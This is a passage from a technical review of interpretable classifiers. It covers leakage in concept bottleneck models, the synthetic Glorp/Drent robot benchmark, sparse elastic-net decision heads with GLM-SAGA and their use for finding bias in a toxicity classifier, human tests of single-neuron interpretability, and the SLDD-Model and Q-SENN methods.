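NCC is the average of this count over all pictures and all classes. Suppose six concepts contribute 5.0, −3.0, 1.6, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 to a class score. Their absolute values add up to 10, and the three largest add up to 9.6, so the count is 3. NEC would count all six weights.

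Both numbers measure how short an explanation is, not what its concept values contain. A single unit that encoded the species under a concept's name would get an excellent score of 1. NCC also ignores the last 5% of the contributions, which can decide between two species with nearly equal scores. It also counts concepts that add the same amount to every class, even though they don't affect the prediction.

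### Concepts named "bird pizza"

De Santis and colleagues tested how much concept names matter by replacing them with nonsense. They put "bird" in front of random dictionary words, making concepts such as "bird pizza", then ran the usual labelling and training on the bird photographs. If accuracy comes from the meaning of the concepts, it should fall sharply with these names.

Even with meaningless concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the black box's 76.7% at an NCC of about 1.5, so one or two of these concepts were enough for a typical decision. This happened because VLG-CBM gives the detector only the concept list for the picture's own class. If "bird pizza" is on the list for one species, the detector can mark it as present only in photographs of that species. A unit that learns to predict this label therefore learns to recognise the species, which is enough for the head to classify the picture.

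De Santis and colleagues fixed this problem by showing the detector every concept for every photograph. Accuracy at low NCC then fell substantially with both real and random names, and the real names did slightly better than the random ones. At an NCC of 5, the real concepts gave 69.1% accuracy, more than seven points below the black box. Class information in the labels therefore accounted for much of VLG-CBM's high accuracy with few concepts.

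De Santis and colleagues estimate that labelling ImageNet with the corrected procedure would take about 300 days on one GPU. The units also learned their labels poorly on the birds. On average, the probability that a unit ranked a test photograph with its concept above one without it was 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Labelling every concept on every photograph removes the shortcut through the class lists, but it does not remove leakage. Using random words as concepts still gave far better accuracy than the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. The paper's own method, M-CBM, which takes its concepts from the backbone's learned features, clearly beat its random-word version at an NCC of 3 to 5. From an NCC of 10 upwards the two were similar, so a bottleneck's accuracy there is no evidence that its names mean anything. De Santis and colleagues say that NCC controls leakage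 without eliminating it.

Random words are a useful control because they need no human concept labels. But they test the system as a whole, so they can't show which units are at fault.

### Robots whose concepts are known

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model, the labels or the concept list. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using artificial pictures, which the researchers labeled with a rule they wrote themselves. The pictures show 7,680 fictional robots built from nine body parts, and the task is to classify each robot as a "Glorp" or a "Drent".

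In the main experiment, each robot gets a score s:

s = 6·(closed mouth) + 6·(round body) + 6·(round head) + 6·(antennae) + 6·(triangular ears) + 8·(pointy feet) − 3·(knees) − 2·(elbows) − 16.5

Each bracket is 1 if the robot has the property and 0 if not. The robot is a Glorp with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4.2s)), where s is its score. A robot with a closed mouth, a round head and pointy feet, and none of the other properties, has a score of 3.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. Adding knees would lower the score to 0.5 and the probability to 89%. With flat feet and no knees, the score would be −4.5 and the robot would be a Drent.

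The researchers made the task harder in two ways. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, too small for the concept detectors to identify knees better than chance. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The 3,800 training robots have only six of these shapes, while the 10,000 test robots have all ten.

#### Five concept lists and three sources of correction

They then tested five versions of the concept list. The true list has seven concepts from the rule and leaves out elbows. The annotators' list imitates what people would write if they had seen only the training robots. It has twelve concepts because it replaces "pointy feet" with one concept for each of the six foot shapes in the sample. The third list keeps those twelve concepts but takes their labels from CLIP. A language model wrote the concepts for one of the last two lists, and CLIP ranked single words for the other.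 The standard bottleneck used the first two lists, and Label-free CBM used the other three.

Corrections came from three sources: the true values, a simulated expert who was right about every concept 80% of the time, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, given a sharper picture of the robot. The procedure corrected concepts only for robots where a correction had more than a 20% chance of changing the answer. The table gives the accuracy before any correction and after correcting every concept of those robots. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy.

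| Concept list | Before | True values | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Annotators' list | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Annotators' list, CLIP labels | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

When corrected with the true concepts, the bottleneck starts out less accurate than the ordinary network and ends four points more accurate. One correction per robot achieves almost all of the gain, bringing accuracy to 91.8%. The expert also helps most with a single correction, which gives 88.6% accuracy. Asking the expert for more lowers accuracy to 86.0%, probably because an expert who is wrong one time in five overwrites values that the detectors had right.

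#### The missing foot shape

With the annotators' list, the bottleneck model is less accurate than the ordinary network because of the robots' feet. About 40% of the test robots have a foot shape that was absent from training. All six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent" for these robots, so the head has no information about whether their feet are pointy, the property with the largest weight in the rule. After all corrections, the model classifies 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. With the true list, the figures are 91% and 93%.

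The researchers tried three designs that let extra information past the concepts, and none beat the ordinary network after perfect corrections.

Concept embedding models came closest to encoding the information the head needed, but in a form it had not learned to use. A probe trained on robots with the unfamiliar foot shapes could identify those shapes from the concept vectors with 99% accuracy. When the probe was trained on the familiar shapes, as the head had been, its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones ranged from 30% to 90%.

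#### Feeding the model its own answers

The results for machine-made concepts are stranger, because correcting the concepts makes those models less accurate. With CLIP's labels, correcting every concept lowered accuracy by 18 points. Bad labels could explain this. If a unit named "round head" actually responds to something else, setting it to the correct value for "round head" would make the model's predictions worse. Leakage is another possible cause.

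To separate the two, the researchers repeated the corrections but entered the model's own answers. They entered "present" if the model rated a concept as more likely present than absent, and "absent" otherwise. This leaves the stated concepts unchanged, so a model that relies only on presence and absence should keep its prediction. For Label-free CBM, however, the entry replaces the graded score with a fixed one set by the percentile rule, which removes any information in the exact score. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for correction, averaged over limits of one, three and all concepts.

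| Concept list | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Annotators' list | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Annotators' list, CLIP labels | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

For the models with machine-made concepts, rounding their own concept predictions to yes or no caused most or all of the drop in accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* concludes that these models depend on leakage. With CLIP's labels, replacing the rounded predictions with the true values lowered accuracy by another 3.4 points, which bad labels may explain. Rounding did not lower the standard bottleneck's accuracy, because its head had been trained on true yes-or-no values.

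The control shows that the models need the exact scores, but there may be legitimate reasons for part of the loss. A score can also express how clearly a concept is visible, and moving it to a percentile may give the head a combination of inputs that was rare in training. In either case, the user's correction makes the answer worse.

#### Two correctors with the same accuracy

The language model and the simulated expert both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. With the true concepts and the annotators' list, the expert's answers recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's recovered only 11%.

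The difference comes from which concepts the expert and the language model get wrong. The expert is equally reliable on every concept, while the language model is right about knees only half the time. Knees also need correcting most often, because the detectors cannot detect them. Swapping only the answers on knees confirmed this explanation. With the true concepts and one correction per robot, the expert's result fell from 88.6% to 84.0%, and the language model's rose from 83.9% to 88.5%.

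Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a corrector, whether a person or a program. Accuracy on the concepts the model gets wrong is more informative. The 11% figure depends on one lightweight language model, and a stronger one might detect the knees.

A practitioner who notices that the detector cannot recognise knees might sensibly constrain the head so that knees cannot count against a Glorp. This sets the knee weight to zero and makes the model more accurate before corrections. But correcting every concept then adds only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, leaving the edited model less accurate than the original.

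#### From robots to real pictures

The researchers can identify a cause in an artificial task because they can change one thing at a time and know the right answer, but they cannot learn from it how common that cause is in practice. The robots have a handful of clearly defined parts, and real experts' mistakes cluster on difficult concepts, as the language model's did. The researchers intend the benchmark for diagnosing models rather than ranking them, and they warn that its accuracies may be higher than real data would allow. They expect a finding to carry over to real tasks with the same mechanism.

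They checked one finding, that correcting machine-made concepts does harm, on two real datasets. The first, Derm7pt, contains skin photographs with seven concepts labelled by clinicians. From the second, a set of bird photographs, they used 25 species. They kept each photograph's original label instead of taking the majority vote, which helps explain why the model trained on human labels started with low accuracy.

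| Collection | Concepts | Before corrections | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | Human labels | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt | Label-free CBM | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Birds, 25 species | Human labels | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds, 25 species | Label-free CBM | 84.8% | 44.5% |

On the skin photographs, Label-free CBM's accuracy fell to 60.0% after two corrections and recovered most of the loss once every concept was correct. On the birds, its accuracy changed little with up to ten corrections but fell 40 points when all the concepts were corrected. The bird figures come from a single training run, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the direction matches the robot results in both collections. Label-free CBM was the more accurate model on both before any correction, so someone comparing only those figures would have chosen the model that gets worse when a doctor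 or birdwatcher corrects its concepts.

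## Sparse decision layers on ImageNet and toxicity classifiers

The features a sparse head uses have no names until people describe them, so misleading names are not a problem at first. Wong and colleagues fitted sparse heads to trained networks.

The purpose was to help developers debug a classifier by discovering when it relies on something it shouldn't, a narrower goal than letting a radiologist check a grade. The experiments covered image classifiers for ImageNet and for ten kinds of scene, and text classifiers that detect positive sentences or toxic Wikipedia comments. The text classifiers use BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of features.

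### A penalty that sets weights to exactly zero

Deleting the small weights of a dense head costs too much accuracy, so Wong and colleagues fit a new head with the elastic net, a method that statisticians published in 2005. It is easiest to follow for a numerical answer y. Each feature is first rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With N training examples, the elastic net chooses the weights βⱼ and the bias β₀ that minimise

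(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ [ α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σⱼ βⱼ² ]

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on the weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the absolute values of the weights and their squares. A classifier uses a separate list of weights for each class and replaces the squared error with a classification loss, but the penalty is the same.

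Only the absolute values produce zeros. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated with one another, that y is also standardised, and that ρⱼ is the correlation between feature j and y. The objective then splits into one small problem per weight:

½βⱼ² − ρⱼβⱼ + λα|βⱼ| + ½λ(1 − α)βⱼ²

Moving a weight away from zero initially lowers the error at the rate |ρⱼ| and raises the penalty at the rate λα. If the correlation is weaker than λα, the move never pays and the weight stays at exactly zero. For a positive correlation above λα, the best weight is

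βⱼ = (ρⱼ − λα) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

The table applies this to three features whose correlations with the answer are 0.50, 0.12 and 0.05.

| λ | α | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Weight of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

In the third row, λα is 0.099, so the weight of the first feature is (0.50 − 0.099) / 1.001, or about 0.40. The second feature's weight is barely nonzero, and the third's is zero. In the last row, the penalty applies only to the squared weights, which shrinks every weight but sets none to zero.

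Penalizing the squares matters when features are correlated. Suppose two features are exact copies and together need a weight of 0.4. The sum of absolute values is 0.4 whether one copy takes all the weight or each takes half, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The sum of squares is 0.16 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so with some of the penalty on the squares, both copies stay in the model. This makes the result more stable but leaves a slightly longer list of features to inspect.

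#### From a hundred heads to one

Each value of λ gives a different head. The solver starts at the smallest λ for which every weight is zero, then lowers λ to a thousandth of that value, usually in 100 steps. The resulting series of heads, from empty to almost dense, is the regularization path. In the example, the path starts at λ = 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. The second feature enters when λ drops below 0.121 and the third when it drops below 0.051. Wong and colleagues suggest that this order can also serve as a rough ranking of the features' usefulness.

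To pick one head, they set aside 10% of the training data and measure every head's accuracy on it. They keep the sparsest head whose accuracy is no more than 5% below the best. For example, if heads with 100, 20 and 8 features per class were 74%, 70% and 61% accurate, they would keep the one with 20. They acknowledge that the 5% is a matter of taste, and a hospital might well prefer a longer explanation to losing that much accuracy.

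### Fitting the head on one graphics card

The standard program for this problem, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time, which is slow with many examples and hard to run in parallel on a GPU. Wong and colleagues wrote a replacement called GLM-SAGA, which Label-free CBM later used to train its head on named concepts.

GLM-SAGA works through the training data in small batches. For each batch it does the following.

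1. It computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would reduce the error on these examples.
2. It corrects this estimate with the gradients stored from its last visit to the same examples and with the average over all stored gradients. A single batch is a noisy sample, and the correction removes much of the noise.
3. It moves the weights a small step in the corrected direction.
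4. It pulls every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any weight that would cross zero to exactly zero. This is the same operation as in the worked example.

Storing a full gradient for every ImageNet picture would take far too much memory. But in a linear head, the gradient for one picture is the prediction error for each class multiplied by the picture's feature values. The program already has the feature values, so it stores only the errors, which are 1,000 numbers per picture instead of about two million.

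The program starts each new λ from the weights it has just found, so it avoids repeating most of the work. On 1,000 pictures with 2,048 features each, glmnet computed a whole path in 2 minutes and GLM-SAGA in 9. On 50,000 pictures, glmnet took almost 13 hours and GLM-SAGA 33 minutes. Part of that difference is due to hardware, since glmnet ran on an ordinary six-core processor and GLM-SAGA on a graphics card. The full path for ImageNet took about six hours.

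Those six hours take the place of concept labelling, since the head learns from class labels alone.

### Accuracy, and the largest weights on their own

The table compares the dense and sparse heads. The last two columns give the accuracy when each head keeps only its largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text. An adversarially trained network is trained on images with small changes designed to make it fail. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the text tasks.

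| Task | Dense head | Sparse head | Dense, largest weights only | Sparse, largest weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.2% | 60.0% | 29.0% | 45.8% |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 91.5% | 90.4% | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |
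| Obscene comments | 80.4% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 72.4% |
| Insults | 72.7% | 77.1% | 50.0% | 75.8% |

On ImageNet, reducing the number of features per class from 2,048 to between 20 and 30 lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved for insults but fell by almost six points for scenes. The sparse heads that Oikarinen and colleagues later fitted to other networks' features were 10 to 12 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and Places365. Whether a short list of features is enough therefore depends on the backbone and the task, and a developer has to test it each time. The absolute scores are out of date, since by 2023 researchers were comparing ImageNet classifiers with accuracies of up to about 85%.

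The ten largest weights per class account for most of the sparse ImageNet head's accuracy, which drops to 10.8% without them. In the dense head, as the first section reported, the ten largest weights give only slightly higher accuracy than all the others together, because many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. If ten features each add 0.5 to a class score and the remaining 2,038 each add 0.005, the ten add 5 and the rest about 10, so someone who read only the top ten would see about a third of the score.

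Wong and colleagues conclude that the largest weights of a dense head consistently fail to capture its behaviour. Their scene classifier is an exception, because its ten largest weights per class did slightly better than the full head. The remaining weights still reached 81.2% without those ten, so the information was redundant, and someone who looked only at the top ten would not have seen that the other weights also carried it.

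The text results need more caution, because a head that gives every comment the same answer scores exactly 50.0% on a test set with equal numbers of both classes. Dropping most features while keeping the old bias can push all the scores to one side of the boundary, even if the five remaining features still rank the comments well. So the collapse shows that five features do not reproduce the dense head's decisions, but they may still carry information. Three of the twelve sparse heads that Wong and colleagues fitted for kinds of toxic comment also fell to exactly 50.0% when they kept only five features.

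### Guessing which picture the classifier prefers

In the simulation study described in the first section, Wong and colleagues tested whether people can use a shorter list of features. Paid annotators used five features of an undisclosed class to guess which of three photographs the network preferred. They did much better with features from the sparse head than with those from the dense one.

| Picture the network preferred | Dense head | Sparse head |
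|---|---|---|
| Any | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Belonged to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Belonged to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

The last row is the most informative because it covers tasks where the network preferred a picture of something outside the class. Annotators with the sparse head still chose that picture in 57.3% of tasks, against 33.3% for guessing, so they were following the features and not just recognising a typical member of the class.

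Wong and colleagues ran 1,000 tasks for each head, on 100 classes. They took one of the three photographs from the top 0.01% of the network's ranking for the class, one from the top 1 to 2%, and one from the top 5 to 10%. Five annotators worked on each task for four cents each. A vote weighted by their confidence decided the answer, so 63.0% is the accuracy of the five annotators together, and an individual may do worse.

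The five features were a random sample of those with at least 5% of the largest weight for the class. The sparse head used about 39 features per class, so the annotators saw roughly an eighth of them. The dense head could have hundreds above that threshold. Some of the gap therefore reflects the share of each head's features that five pictures can show. That is a fair measure of the benefit of sparsity, but it doesn't show that the features the sparse head uses are individually clearer.

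The headline results come from different networks. The study used the adversarially trained network, whose sparse head was only 57.7% accurate in the version shown to annotators. The loss of 1.8 points was measured on the ordinary network, on which nobody ran this study.

### Identity words in a toxicity classifier

The best evidence for the method comes from the toxicity classifiers. Other researchers had already found that Toxic-BERT treated mentions of certain groups of people as a sign of toxicity, by collecting extra labels recording which groups each comment mentioned. Wong and colleagues looked for the same fault without those labels.

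Each feature was described by a word cloud of the words that raise its value most. These words were found with LIME, a method that removes words from a sentence to estimate how much each one changes the feature's value, and the estimates were averaged over many sentences. In the sparse head, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for the features that indicate toxicity. In the dense head, they made up only 7.5% even for the ten most important features, so a developer reading those word clouds could have missed that the model linked these words to toxicity.

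A second model, Debiased-BERT, was trained using a method meant to remove this bias. Identity words no longer counted towards toxicity in its sparse head, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that count against toxicity. This suggests that the training reversed the bias instead of removing it.

Wong and colleagues tested this prediction by adding the word "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly classified as toxic. With the sparse head, the classification changed to non-toxic for 74.4% of them. With the original dense head, it changed for 62.2% of the same comments. The sparse head had therefore exposed a fault in the model that people were actually using, although nobody had designed a test to look for it.

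The size of the effect is less certain. In the three examples they print, the toxicity score fell by only 0.03 to 0.06, from just above the cut-off of 0.5 to just below it. They also report no result for an unrelated word such as "furniture", and adding any harmless word to a short insult may lower its score slightly.

#### Swapping one word

A developer can also use the same word clouds to work out how to change a model's answer. For a sentence that the sentiment classifier rates as positive, the procedure finds a word that raises a feature that contributes to a positive rating, and replaces it with a word that lowers that feature. Replacing "likable" in "something likable about the marquis" with "irritating" reduced the score from 0.73 to 0.34.

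These swaps reversed the prediction in 73.1% of cases with the sparse head and 52.2% with the dense one. The difference between the heads matters more than the 73.1% alone, because replacing "likable" with "irritating" should affect any sentiment classifier. In the dense head, many other features also respond to the sentence, so changing one is more often not enough to reverse the prediction.

### Errors that depend on one feature

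For a misclassified picture, the head makes it easy to find the feature most responsible. If p is the class the network chose, l the correct class and fᵢ the value of feature i, then

γᵢ = (w_{p,i} − w_{l,i}) · fᵢ

is how much that feature favours the wrong class over the right one. Suppose a photograph of a suspension bridge scores 3.0 for "pier" and 2.6 for "suspension bridge", and one feature contributes 0.9 to the first score and 0.2 to the second. Its γ is 0.7, more than the gap of 0.4. Setting the feature to zero leaves 2.1 and 2.4, and the answer becomes correct.

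Wong and colleagues report that zeroing a single feature corrects over 30% of the sparse head's ImageNet errors. For the adversarially trained network, they report 26%, or 5,673 images, in the appendix. They give no figure for a dense head, so it is unclear how much of this effect depends on sparsity.

This gives a developer a possible cause of the error to investigate, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate in use, because finding the feature requires knowing the correct class. Setting the feature to zero for every picture would also harm the classes that depend on it. To test whether people could recognise the cause, Wong and colleagues showed annotators 1,330 of the misclassified pictures, without class names, next to images representing the features. The annotators judged that the responsible feature matched the picture in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen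 feature. In 60.1% of cases, they thought it matched better than the feature that most favoured the correct class.

So most of these errors have a cause that people can see. The network misclassified one picture because it associated the red tips in it with maracas, and the remedy would be to add training pictures of maracas without red tips. The head also helps explain which classes the network confuses. The more features two classes share, the more often the network mistakes one for the other.

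### Who describes the features, and from what

The six hours of computing produce a list of numbered features. LIME can compile the word clouds for text automatically, but everything after the computing depends on people looking at pictures when the features come from images, so Wong and colleagues again hired annotators.

They looked for features that two classes share and showed annotators the three pictures from each class with the highest values for that feature. Annotators said whether all six pictures had a pattern in common, described it in their own words, and said whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. Pictures from two classes have much less in common than pictures from one, which makes it harder to misidentify the cause of the high values. Six pictures of snorkellers, for example, all contain masks, skin and water, and any of these could be the cause.

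Annotators could identify the shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse head than with the dense one. They found, among others, a feature for chain-link fences that counted towards "ballplayer" and one for water that counted towards "snorkel". Wong and colleagues then edited water into photographs of other things and got the network to predict "snorkel". This is much stronger evidence for a feature's name than a resemblance between pictures, but they edited the photographs by hand and give examples without a success rate.

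Naming all 2,048 features would cost about $717, with one task per feature and five annotators earning seven cents each per task. Unlike the cost of concept labels, this cost does not grow with the number of training pictures. However, retraining the backbone changes the features, so they must be named again.

#### Synthetic pictures and their price

In the simulation study and the study of errors, annotators saw feature visualizations, which are synthetic pictures, rather than photographs of what a feature responds to. A program makes each picture by starting from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changing its pixels to increase the feature's value. With an ordinary network, this tends to produce a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to a person, so the program needs additional rules that favour smoother images. An adversarially trained network has learned not to respond to such patterns,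 so the procedure produces recognisable shapes and textures without those rules.

For this reason Wong and colleagues used adversarially trained networks wherever people had to judge synthetic pictures. The table above shows that this lowers accuracy from 74.0% to 61.2% before any sparsity, seven times the loss from making the ordinary network's head sparse. A developer has to either accept this loss to get features that look as clear as those in the paper or work with the less clear pictures from an ordinary network.

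### What the chosen features determine

Wong and colleagues contrast their method with techniques for finding human concepts in a trained network, where a concept may be present without affecting the answer. They write that the features used in a sparse head "entirely determine the model's behavior".

A sparse head computes its scores from only a few features, so two photographs with the same values on those features get the same scores, whatever else differs between them. This is an advantage over a dense head, where a reader's explanation always leaves out some features, and over Post-hoc CBM with its residual, where unnamed features can overrule the named ones.

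But the sentence applies the claim to "high-level concepts", as if they were the same as the features. If annotators call a feature "water" and its value also rises for blue tiles, the explanation "because of the water" is false for a tiled wall, even though the calculation is complete and correct.

The claim also leaves out how the backbone computes those features. In an extreme case, the backbone might compute one feature per class. The head would then need only one weight per class, the sparsest possible result, and its explanation would be "this is a snorkel because the snorkel feature is high". ImageNet heads instead use 20 to 30 features for each of 1,000 classes, so each of the 2,048 features serves about 10 to 15 classes on average.

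That average also makes features harder to name accurately. A person who names a feature from the images that activate it most strongly may see only one or two of the classes that use it, while the head relies on it for ten others.

### Later tests of single neurons

Sparse decision layers can explain a decision only if single features mean something to people. Researchers who study these features one at a time usually call them neurons or units. A well-known reason to doubt that they have clear meanings is that some respond to more than one thing. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) mentions neurons that respond both to cats and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by having patterns share neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) point out in *Choosing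 the right basis for interpretability* that a single unit may then respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns. A head that used such a feature for "tabby cat" would also raise that class's score slightly for every car.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people understand 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw nine pictures that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. When the two photographs came from the very top and bottom of the unit's range, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Units from newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than those from GoogLeNet, a design then almost ten years old.

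Accuracy fell sharply with slightly less extreme photographs, when the one that activated the unit more strongly came from the 99th percentile, so that 1% of pictures activate the unit even more. This is a serious problem for a head that uses each feature for 10 to 15 ImageNet classes, because 1% of the pictures is equivalent to only ten classes. People's understanding of the unit therefore starts to fail within the range the head depends on.

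Zimmermann and colleagues also tested synthetic pictures and found them considerably more helpful when the network was adversarially trained, which supports Wong and colleagues' choice of such a network. Real photographs were still far more helpful for every network, and people performed close to chance with synthetic pictures when the task was slightly harder. Showing annotators photographs might therefore have raised the 63.0% in the simulation study, and would have removed the need for an adversarially trained network.

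Even the 80% overstates how interpretable the units are. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but participants still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. The three-photograph task from 2021 seems less vulnerable to this shortcut, since annotators shown features of the dense head stayed near chance.

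The same researchers asked people to describe units of sparse autoencoders, which should be easier to describe than ordinary neurons, in their own words and rate their confidence. People were most confident about units from DINOv2, but of the six networks tested, it ranked last on how well they could locate where a unit was active and how much their descriptions agreed. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a name is right, which is also a reason not to weight annotators' votes by it.

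#### Scoring neurons without people

Human tests are too expensive to run on every unit. By the 2023 estimate, testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 would cost about $7,300, ten times the cost of naming them.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants in the two-photograph test with a program. It compares each new photograph with the example pictures, using a measure of similarity fitted to human judgements, and estimates the probability of a correct choice. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with those of human participants, close to the maximum of 0.82 that chance variation in the human answers would allow. They then used the program to select the easiest and hardest units in two networks, and tests with new participants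 confirmed the difference.

Across 835 networks and more than 70 million units, more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, but interpretability also varied widely within each network. This variation is useful for sparse heads because a developer could score all the features first and favor the clearer ones when fitting the head. The elastic net selects features by how well they predict the class, regardless of how readable they are. However, the score has the same weakness as the test, since both use only the extremes of a unit's range.

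Some neurons respond to only one thing. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) lists examples in networks and in brains, and offers a mathematical explanation. If the world consists of distinct causes, only a few of which are present at once, and neurons cannot have negative values, the best code gives each cause its own neuron. ResNet-50's features are never negative, but how well photographs fit the assumption about causes is an open question. The proof also describes an optimum that an actual network may not reach.

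A developer with a fixed backbone can only choose among the features it already has. Later systems also change the features, either by retraining the backbone after the selection or by replacing neurons with the units of a sparse autoencoder. However, in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) say there is inconclusive evidence that such units are easier to interpret.

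## Retraining a network to use five features per class

The sparse heads of the previous section use whatever features the backbone already has, which limits how short an explanation can be. With 20 to 30 features per ImageNet class, they lose about two points of accuracy. With five or fewer per class on average, accuracy falls from 76.1% to 58.0%. Norrenbrock and colleagues recover most of this loss by fitting the head and then retraining the backbone to suit it. Their Hannover group has published three main versions, the SLDD-Model, Q-SENN and QPM, all of which can be trained without concept labels.

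### From 2,048 features to a shared pool of 50

The SLDD-Model, whose name stands for "sparse low-dimensional decision", takes four steps.

1. Train an ordinary dense network with an extra loss term that pushes its features to respond to different parts of the picture.
2. Select 50 of the 2,048 features. A variant of GLM-SAGA admits one new feature at a time until the pool is full.
3. Fit a sparse head on the pool, take a version with up to ten non-zero weights per class on average, and delete the smallest weights until the average is five.
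4. Freeze the head and train the backbone for another 40 passes through the data, so that each feature adapts to the classes that use it.

The table shows how the fourth step affects ResNet-50, with five features per class throughout. The dense network scores 86.6% on the birds and 76.1% on ImageNet.

| Features available | Birds, before step 4 | Birds, after | ImageNet, before step 4 | ImageNet, after |
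|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 84.0% | 86.5% | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| 50 | 81.7% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 72.8% |

On ImageNet, retraining adds 28 points when the pool has only 50 features. The 76.7% in the first row is not evidence that sparsity improves a classifier, because the dense network did not get the 40 extra passes.

#### A loss that spreads features over the picture

Five features that all respond to a bird's head would waste most of a short explanation. Let pₗ(x) be the share of feature l's grid that falls on location x, computed with a softmax over all locations. Let uₗ be a factor that grows with the feature's value on this picture and with its weight for the predicted class. The extra term is

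L_div = −Σₓ maxₗ uₗ pₗ(x)

and training minimises the classification loss plus β times L_div. Suppose there are two locations and two features, each with 90% of its grid on one location and a factor of 1. If both features favour the same location, the maxima are 0.9 and 0.1, and L_div is −1.0. If they favour different locations, both maxima are 0.9, and L_div is −1.8, so training prefers the second arrangement.

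The loss term raised accuracy on the birds by 1.2 points with all features available and by 0.6 points with 50 features. But it encourages features to respond to different places in the image, which is only a proxy for having different meanings. A beak's colour and shape are separate concepts in the same place, and the loss term discourages the network from using a separate feature for each.

#### Why the pool has fewer features than classes

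Without a limit on the pool of features, many of the features the models use are specific to a single class and explain little about it. With a pool of 50, the 200 bird species have to share features, and each feature is used for 20 species on average. On ImageNet, the average is 100 classes per feature.

Features that detect whole classes also occur in widely used networks. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) fitted sparse heads to two published versions of ResNet-50. The newer version reached 66% on ImageNet with only 1.1 features per class, so most classes had a feature that almost no other class used. *Q-SENN* therefore built on the older version, whose features are more general.

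### Weights with three possible values

In the SLDD-Model, a feature can have a weight of 0.9 for one class and 0.2 for another. Fine-tuning can then improve the first class's score by raising the feature's value on pictures of that class, and the feature drifts towards detecting that class. Q-SENN prevents this by quantizing every weight to α, 0 or −α.

The procedure starts from the least penalised head on the regularization path. It keeps the weights with the largest absolute values, an average of five per class, and sets the rest to zero. It then replaces the kept weights with their average absolute value α, preserving the signs, so a feature counts for a class, against it or not at all. If a head had the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.05 and could keep three, α would be 0.7 and the new weights would be 0.7, −0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0.

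Q-SENN also alternates between fitting a head and fine-tuning the backbone, repeating this cycle four times. As the features become more general, each new head can drop connections that were based on coincidences in the training data.

On the bird pictures, the feature that contributed most to the predicted class accounted for 46.9% of all contributions in the SLDD-Model and 30.0% in Q-SENN. Five equal contributions would be 20% each. Q-SENN's features also behave more like yes-or-no properties than those of a dense network. For 80% of Q-SENN's features, the values on the training pictures form exactly two clusters, compared with 15% in the dense network.

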